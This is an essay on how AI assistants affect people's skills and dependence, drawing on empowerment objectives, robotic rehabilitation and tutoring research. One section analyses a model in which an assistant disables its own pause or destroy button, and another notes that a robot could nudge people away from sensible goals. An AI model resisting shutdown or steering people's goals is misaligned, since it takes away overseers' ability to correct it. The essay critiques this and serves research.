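Skills that improve work done with the assistant are an exception. If the lesson also helps the person catch the assistant's errors and raises aided accuracy from 95% to 96%, the gains make up for the lesson's short-term loss after 35 later tasks, even if the assistant never fails. Real assistants also have options partway between doing the task and teaching it, such as withdrawing help gradually.

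### How the proposed objectives treat learning

Du and colleagues' shortcut does not include skill. The successor-representation method counts the future, and a version that looked only for the most empowering action at each step did far worse. But the full method counts only later steps in a game, and it takes the player's way of acting as given.

Heitzig and Potham's framework lets a person's behavior depend on the state. They suggest letting β, which sets how reliably someone picks better actions, vary with the state too, and note that this would give the assistant a reason to seek states where β is higher. If a lesson raises β and the assistant's model includes this effect, the objective will reward the lesson. But a designer has to build the effect into the model, and Heitzig and Potham's detailed analysis of the assistant's behavior assumes that people don't learn.

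With people like that, an assistant can only work around their mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the assistant can ask for confirmation before it acts. By the paper's formula, asking once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, but the person still gives the wrong command just as often. This help is useful, and people shouldn't have to endure their own slips for the sake of practice. But an assistant that can only accommodate errors will never find that it would be better to remove their cause.

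Ellis and colleagues follow the same pattern in an assistant for programmers. They use effective empowerment with a discount of 0, so later states don't count. They reason that predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant should write it and leave the real decisions to the person. To train the assistant, they take programs and find the longest next stretch of code whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. The threshold was one in sixteen in the version they tested with people.

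Eighteen programmers each spent 15 minutes with this new assistant and 15 with an ordinary one that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Fourteen preferred the new assistant. Overall, the programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

For an experienced programmer, this division of labor seems sensible. But code that a language model can easily predict may be exactly what a beginner needs to practice, and the model's estimate doesn't account for who is typing. The study measured preferences and accepted suggestions, so it can't show whether people later programmed better or worse on their own.

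### Planning for the assistant's absence

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose having the assistant plan as if it might break down. The designer adds an invented probability δ to the assistant's model of the world. This is the chance, at each step, that the assistant breaks down, temporarily or permanently, and then does nothing.

They set δ above 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is the assistant's own discount on future power. If γ_r is 0.99, δ must exceed 1% per step. A discount of 0.99 works like a 1% chance at each step that nothing afterwards matters, so with a higher δ, the assistant will probably fail while results still count.

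Teaching becomes the better choice with far fewer later tasks if the assumed failure is permanent. In the teaching example, with δ at 2% and failures that last for one task, teaching is better only if more than 50 tasks follow. If the first failure is permanent, ten are enough, because the assistant would miss slightly more than one of them on average.

The remedy has a downside if the assistant is more reliable than it assumes. Suppose it plans with a q of 5% and expects 40 later tasks, so it teaches. If q is actually 1%, teaching leaves the person with 0.21 fewer successes on average. For most office work, that loss is probably small enough to accept as insurance.

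A more serious difficulty is that the assistant can prepare for absence without teaching. If its model still treats skill as fixed, it might unlock doors or leave written instructions, but it would assign no value to a lesson. Both could help, but the person would still need skill to handle cases that nobody prepared for. The remedy therefore encourages teaching only if the model also includes learning.

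Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant would teach people useful skills, but they call this an intuition and neither prove nor test it. They say that reducing dependence would take additional changes, and they suggest that the assistant plan for the possibility of becoming corrupt and working against people. This would presumably make it less likely to choose arrangements that leave people dependent on it.

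### Why dependence makes an assistant harder to pause

The same objective also affects whether people can switch the assistant off. Heitzig and Potham analyze an assistant that can enable or disable its own pause button. The person has y bits of power from other sources while the assistant is running and x bits while it is paused. An enabled button adds one bit, since the person can choose whether to use it. The assistant expects them to do so with probability p at each opportunity. When x and y are both large, it prefers to enable the button if:

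p × γ_r × (y − x) < 1

The left side is roughly the power that the person is likely to lose by pausing, and the right side is the one bit that the button adds. If y is 100, x is 90 and γ_r is 0.99, the assistant enables the button only if p is below about 10%. Heitzig and Potham's more exact calculation gives a limit of about 9%.

If people's skills lapse and x falls to 80, the limit drops to about 5% by the approximate formula. If teaching raises x to 98 instead, the limit rises to about 50%. The more people lose without the assistant, the less likely it is to let them pause it. Their skills could then lapse further, because people who can't pause the assistant have fewer occasions to work without it.

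For most settings, however, the assistant disables a separate button that would destroy it, because the loss would be permanent. Heitzig and Potham already warned in 2025 that a robot that considers itself very empowering might disable even the pause button. They leave open whether this is undesirable, since the robot would do so only when it increases human power according to their measure.

Disabling the pause button seems clearly undesirable if the measure or the model can be wrong. People most need to pause an assistant when it is doing harm without recognizing it. An assistant that overestimates y will also overestimate the loss from a pause, so it may disable the button when people have good reason to press it. This is a toy model, and a developer could build a pause button that the assistant can't disable. But people who depend heavily on the assistant might still be reluctant to press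 the button.

### How much dependence is acceptable

These calculations assume that more ability is better, but people often give up skills. Practice takes hours that they could spend on something else, and few accountants regret losing the ability to keep a paper ledger. When Nq is below 1, the teaching assistant causes more failures than it prevents, so declining the lesson is reasonable. People also give up options for things they value more. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has far fewer vacation choices after deciding to have a child. No one would want an assistant to discourage them from having a child just to keep their options open.

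The parents know roughly what they are giving up, but a skill usually lapses through hundreds of small decisions to let the assistant handle one more task, each of which does almost no harm. The bookkeeper may never have decided to give up the ability to reconcile accounts alone. Nq also leaves out the effects on other people. When one bookkeeper is ill, a colleague can take over, but if the whole firm uses the same assistant, an outage affects everyone at once. A choice that is reasonable for each bookkeeper may then leave the firm unable to close its books.

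Others hold that people need to keep some unaided ability even if they rarely use it, because someone has to notice when the assistant is wrong, and a customer who can't work without a product has little power to refuse a price rise. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, counts encouraging learning as one form of support. It cites concerns that the workforce will become less capable as people do fewer mental tasks themselves. In the tests, a simulated user, typically a student, asks for guidance on a question and asks not to be given the answer. An assistant scores well if it helps substantially without giving the answer away.

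But those users asked to be taught, so a good score doesn't show that an assistant should teach a bookkeeper who only wants finished accounts. Nobody can keep up every skill, and a firm may need only a few people who can work unaided. The case for keeping up a skill yourself is strongest where no one else could step in quickly enough, as in a cockpit or an operating room.

Using power as a limit instead of a goal could protect a reserve without pushing people to learn ever more. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule under which an assistant could pursue other aims as long as it didn't expect people's long-term power to fall below the present level. To protect unaided skill, the assistant would also have to plan for its own absence, because otherwise better results with the assistant could make up for the loss of that skill.

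A third view is that the choice belongs to the person. Only the bookkeeper knows whether she means to stay in the job for twenty years or leave in the spring, and most of the time and effort spent on practice is hers. An objective that counts every possible goal equally would give weight to skills she doesn't want to use. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant gradually learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly. Even then, an assistant that maximized her future power might overrule her. They expect their assistant to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks she is very unlikely to use them that way, and the same reasoning could lead it to refuse to do a task that she would rather not learn.

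The main objection is that what people accept from moment to moment may not be what they would choose on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* warns that AI systems optimized for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's power in the long run, and the students in the Turkish experiment overestimated how much they had learned with AI. This is a good reason not to treat each request for help as consent to losing a skill, but a weaker reason to overrule people, because better information could correct the mistake. *Who's in Charge?* recommends making people more aware of the drawbacks, so that their consent is better informed, and having assistants check in with them occasionally. If a bookkeeper sees that her unaided accuracy has fallen from 74% to 70% and decides that she doesn't mind, she has made a real choice.

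That answer is enough only when the consequences fall mainly on her. A surgeon's patients have not agreed to the surgeon losing skill, and most of them could not judge the risk. For such work, it makes sense for hospitals, airlines or regulators to set the minimum skill level, and for individuals to decide how far above it to stay.

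## Adjusting help as a person's ability changes

Even when everyone agrees that a person should keep or gain a skill, an assistant has to decide how much to help on each attempt. Designers of rehabilitation robots faced this problem early. After a stroke or a spinal cord injury, patients may practice reaching or walking in a machine that can move the limb for them. The machine has to help enough to keep them from falling or getting discouraged, without doing the exercise for them.

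### When the robot does the exercise

*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes the "guidance hypothesis" that physically guiding a movement can reduce learning. Guidance changes the task and leaves the learner less to work out. For example, a child whose parent holds the bicycle upright practices pedaling but not balancing.

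People may also put in less effort when a robot helps them, which researchers call slacking. In one study that Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer cite, people with spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking in a stiff robot than when therapists helped them by hand. In another, stroke patients let a robot do most of the work of lifting their arm.

One remedy is for the robot to wait to help until the patient has started to move or has pushed hard enough. But some patients may do just enough to trigger the help and then let the robot do the rest. The alternative is "assist-as-needed" control, in which the robot keeps adjusting its help to the patient's performance and reduces it when it can.

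### Why the robot has to fade first

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out how fast the help should fade. They studied healthy people walking on a treadmill while a robot pushed one leg upward during each step. Participants stepped too high until they learned to press down against the push. The robot could also help by canceling part of its own push.

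Their model of the learner has one line:

next effort = f × last effort + g × last error

Effort is how hard the person presses down, and error is how many centimeters too high they stepped. The forgetting factor, f, is the share of effort that carries over to the next step, and g is the force they add for each centimeter of error. In earlier tests, f averaged 0.76 and g averaged 0.8 newtons per centimeter. Every 3 newtons of uncanceled push raises the foot another centimeter.

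After a perfect step, the person's effort drops by 24%. In this model, slacking is part of how people learn to move, and they can slack without being lazy or even deciding to.

Suppose the robot pushes with 30 newtons and gives no help. The first step is 10 centimeters too high, the second 7.3 and the third 6.0. The person eventually settles at 15.8 newtons of effort and an error of 4.7 centimeters.

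Emken and colleagues derived the robot's rule by minimizing a weighted sum of squared error and squared help, which produced a rule of the same form as the person's. With their settings, the robot adds about 0.8 newtons per centimeter of error, as the person does, but its forgetting factor is only 0.4. The table compares this robot with one whose factor is 0.9, with forces in newtons and errors in centimeters. It omits a term that lets the robot anticipate the push, to keep the arithmetic simple.

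| Step | Person (robot at 0.4) | Robot at 0.4 | Error | Person (robot at 0.9) | Robot at 0.9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| Long run | 13.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 2.1 |

The person and the robot respond equally to each error, so whichever keeps more of its previous force eventually supplies more of the force. In the long run, each one's force is proportional to 1 / (1 − f), where f is the fraction of its previous force that it keeps. This value is 4.2 for the person, 1.7 for the fast-fading robot and 10 for the slow-fading one. A therapist who looked only at step height would prefer the slow-fading robot because it roughly halves the error, but the person using it makes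 only about half the effort.

Emken and colleagues tested these predictions by suddenly switching off the push. People who had learned to press down then stepped too low, and the size of this after-effect showed how much they had learned. With the basic assist-as-needed robot, ten people at first made much smaller errors than they had without help. But the robot kept responding to the natural variation in their steps, so its help never faded completely.

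The researchers then made it largely ignore errors within each person's normal range. After a small error, the help now shrank to 40% of its previous level with each step, leaving about 1% after five steps. It faded to zero for all ten people, and their after-effects were similar to those after practice without help.

Four of them also tried a robot with a factor of 0.9. It ended up canceling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the after-effects were significantly smaller.

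How quickly a robot should fade its help depends on the person. The forgetting factor had a standard deviation of 0.21 between people. If it follows a bell curve, a robot set at 0.7 would fade its help faster than the average person forgets, but more slowly than about two in five people do. Emken and colleagues note that even when fading help works, people probably adapt more slowly with it than with no help, because they meet the full push only gradually. They recommend it where large errors are dangerous or discouraging.

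### Mixed results with patients

Healthy people adapted to the treadmill robot within minutes, whereas recovery from a stroke takes months. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 randomized trials in which the groups differed only in whether the robot helped, how much it helped, or how it helped. These are five of the comparisons, with average gains on a 66-point scale of arm movement.

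| First group | Second group | People | Gain in first group | Gain in second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help as needed | Constant guidance | 38 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Help as needed | No help | 19 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Help with finger movements | No help | 19 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Enough help to succeed 82% of the time | Enough help to succeed 55% of the time | 30 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Help in every session | Help in half of the sessions | 13 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

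Adjusting the help worked better than constant guidance in the first trial, but made no clear difference compared with no help in the second. The last row seems to contradict the guidance hypothesis, because the patients who got more help improved more. But that trial was tiny, and its robot gave patients time to move their hand themselves and stepped in only if they failed, so they still had a reason to try.

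In the nine trials that Choudhuri and colleagues could combine, patients with the more helpful or more responsive robot did better by 0.43 standard deviations. The 95% interval is from just below zero to 0.86, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

*Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury* (Frullo, Elinger and colleagues, 2017) compared assist-as-needed control with a method in which the robot took over once the patient had pushed hard enough. After ten sessions, arm function had not improved significantly in either group. Movements became smoother and more accurate in both groups, and more so with assist-as-needed control. Only 14 people completed the study, short of the planned 20, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

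The largest trial of robot training had more discouraging results. Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, randomly assigned 770 stroke patients to robot training, extra sessions with a therapist or usual care. After three months, 44% of the robot group, 50% of the therapist group and 42% of the usual-care group had reached the target for improvement, and none of the differences were statistically significant. The trial did not compare ways of adjusting the robot's help, so a better way of adjusting it might still improve results.

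There is fairly good evidence, then, that badly adjusted help reduces effort. The evidence that well-adjusted help improves recovery is much weaker.

### The assistance dilemma in tutoring

Tutors face the same choice when they decide whether to explain a step or let a student struggle. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, called this the "assistance dilemma". Giving information saves time and keeps students from getting stuck, but withholding it makes them recall or work out the answer, which can help them remember it. The right balance depends on the student, the material and how long the benefit has to last, and Koedinger and Aleven did not offer a general formula for it.

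The best-studied compromise is to start with worked examples and gradually remove steps. To teach a trainee to record a foreign-currency payment, a tutor might first show all three steps: finding the day's exchange rate, converting the amount and recording any gain or loss. The next example leaves the last step blank, the one after that the last two, and then the trainee does everything. In experiments that Alexander Renkl and colleagues published in 2002, students who learned this way did better on similar problems than students who alternated between complete examples and unsolved problems. The benefit was less clear for unfamiliar kinds of problem.

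Worked examples help novices but can hinder someone who already knows the method. Novices who have to search for a method have less attention left for understanding the steps. Experts already have one, so when they read an explanation they check it against what they know without practicing anything. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues call this the "expertise reversal effect". In their 2001 study, trade apprentices learning to program relay circuits at first learned more from worked examples, but solving problems became more effective as they gained experience.

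A fixed schedule for removing steps will therefore be too fast for some students and too slow for others. In 2010 Ron Salden, Aleven and colleagues compared a fixed schedule with one that removed steps as each student showed they understood them. Students using the adaptive version did better on at least some later tests, both in a laboratory and in a classroom. This supports tracking skill more directly than the robot trials do, although the tutor had the advantage that every step of every problem was known.

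### Two systems that plan for learning

Fading responds to what a learner has just done. A system can also predict how each of its possible actions will change the learner and choose those that lead to more skill later.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that taught people to operate it. People steered the arm with hand gestures, but software made it drift in one direction, as if it had a faulty motor. The researchers recorded 12 people getting used to the arm and trained a neural network to predict how their beliefs about its movements changed with experience. The robot then planned actions that would correct those beliefs quickly while changing the person's commands as little as possible. Each movement was an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's.

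Ten other people tried to trace a diamond with and without this teaching. The drift went in a different direction in each condition, and the order of the conditions varied. With teaching, the robot at first exaggerated the drift to make the problem easier to notice. People's own commands were then significantly closer to the best possible ones than when they learned alone (p = 0.001).

Participants did not feel that they had improved more or understood the robot better, so an assistant that relied on their ratings would have had no reason to teach. But they had only about three minutes in each condition, and the study did not report how well they steered afterwards without the teaching.

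The same method can change what people want. In a simulation, a person was steering an object toward a tray that was too full, and the robot nudged them toward a different one. This is useful when the robot is right about the tray. But Tian and colleagues assumed that the robot was right, and an assistant that is wrong about a person's goals could use the same planning to lead them to abandon a sensible goal.

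Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, chose what people should practice instead of helping them do it. Participants wore a device that measured 20 finger joints and had to discover how bending their fingers moved a cursor to four targets. Three groups of 12 healthy young adults each made 480 attempts:

- One group got the targets in random order.
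- Another always got the target with the worst recent results.
- For the third, a particle filter estimated how well each person understood the link between fingers and cursor, and the system planned four targets ahead.

The planned group reached an estimated 80% of full learning in 109 fewer attempts than the random group and 80 fewer than the group that practiced its worst target. But these estimates come from the same kind of model that chose the targets. The comparison was also not fully randomized, because the random group had to go first to provide the data for building the model.

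The straightness of the cursor's path is a more independent measure. The planned group's paths were significantly straighter than either other group's. The planned group also needed about 50 attempts per movement to meet the strictest standard, compared with 79 for the random group. People who always practiced their worst target had less straight paths than the random group, perhaps because they got the hardest movements more often. A simple rule based on recent failures may therefore help little. The experiment ended when the training did, so it didn't measure how much people remembered later.

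Planning ahead also depends on having the right model of the person. When Kamboj and colleagues simulated a learner but gave the planner a model of a different learner, planning further ahead made the results worse. Adding some randomness to the choice of targets reduced the harm. An assistant with only a rough estimate of how fast someone learns or forgets should probably plan a short way ahead and check often.

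### What carries over to general assistants

The treadmill robot measured an error on every step, had a definition of a good step, and worked with people who had come to practice. A general AI assistant usually has none of these advantages. The bookkeeper wants finished accounts, nobody has set her a curriculum, and her results with the assistant are weak evidence of her own skill.

Mistakes also have more serious consequences in bookkeeping. If the treadmill robot withdraws too much help, someone steps a few centimeters too high and the robot corrects itself a second later, but if the bookkeeper's assistant withdraws too much, a client may get the wrong accounts. The assistant can reduce this risk by checking her answer afterwards, as in the planned trials.

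The robot experiments still point to a risk in reducing help only when the person does more. The person has no reason to do more while the results are good, so the help may never shrink. If the aim is to build skill, help should shrink by default and return when unaided results get worse. Assistants can do this easily in several ways.

### Hints before answers

An assistant can give a hint or an explanation and hold back the answer until the person has tried. In 2022 Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina published three experiments in which people made choices about nutrition with a simulated AI. When it gave a recommendation and an explanation, people chose better but learned nothing, even if they had made their own choice first. When it gave only the explanation, they chose better and also learned, probably because they had to use the explanation to reach a decision.

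Trying a problem first can also help when the AI then explains the answer. In a 2023 experiment with about 1,200 people, Harsh Kumar and colleagues found that people learned more from a language model's explanations of math problems than from seeing only the right answers, and that the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problems first. Such gains aren't assured, since the guided tutor in the Turkish schools prevented harm but did no better than a textbook.

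Hints work only if people read them. Aleven and Koedinger reported in 2000 that students using a geometry tutor often clicked straight through to the last hint, which gave the answer. People may also resent being slowed down. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before they saw or accepted an AI's advice. These designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

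Hints are therefore best kept for skills the person wants to learn. If the bookkeeper asks for help 30 times a day and each hint adds a minute to her work, getting hints for everything would take half an hour, compared with four minutes if she got them only for four foreign-currency entries.

### Asking whether to teach or finish

The simplest way to find out which skills matter to someone is to ask. The bookkeeper could tell the assistant to teach her currency conversion and do everything else itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all offered a basic form of this option since 2025, through learning modes in their chatbots.

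The evidence for this option is indirect. The programmers and fraction solvers who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than those who asked for answers, but they chose the kind of help themselves instead of being assigned it. People who choose this option can also reverse it with one click, and may do so when they are busy.

It may help to have people choose in advance how much help they will get. In a study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002), most students who could set their own binding deadlines for three papers chose earlier dates than they had to, but the group's grades were lower than those of students whose teacher had spaced the deadlines evenly. People seem to know they need some commitment, but they don't always choose the best one. An assistant could suggest a plan, let the person change it and review it with them every few months.

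### Regular work without help

Unaided work gives the assistant evidence it otherwise lacks of what a person can do alone, and it gives the person practice. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, some students studied a passage four times, while others studied it once and then tried three times to recall it. The first group remembered more after five minutes (83% to 71%), but the second remembered more after a week (61% to 40%). A system that tested the students only on the first day would have recommended repeated study, the less effective method for remembering the passage a week later.

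Tatel's results suggest that occasional practice also helps people keep physical skills. Neither result shows how often someone who works with an AI assistant all day should work without it. That probably depends on the skill, as it did for pilots' hand control and navigation.

The bookkeeper could combine all of these options. She chooses to learn currency conversion, gets hints on most entries, and does two entries a day without help, which the assistant checks afterwards. If at least 18 of the 20 unaided entries are right after two weeks, the assistant stops giving hints unless she asks. Someone who can do 60% of the entries would almost never pass this test, but someone who can do 80% would pass about one time in five by luck. She therefore needs to keep doing the two checked entries a day after the hints stop, so the assistant can bring them back if it stopped too soon or if she loses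 the skill.
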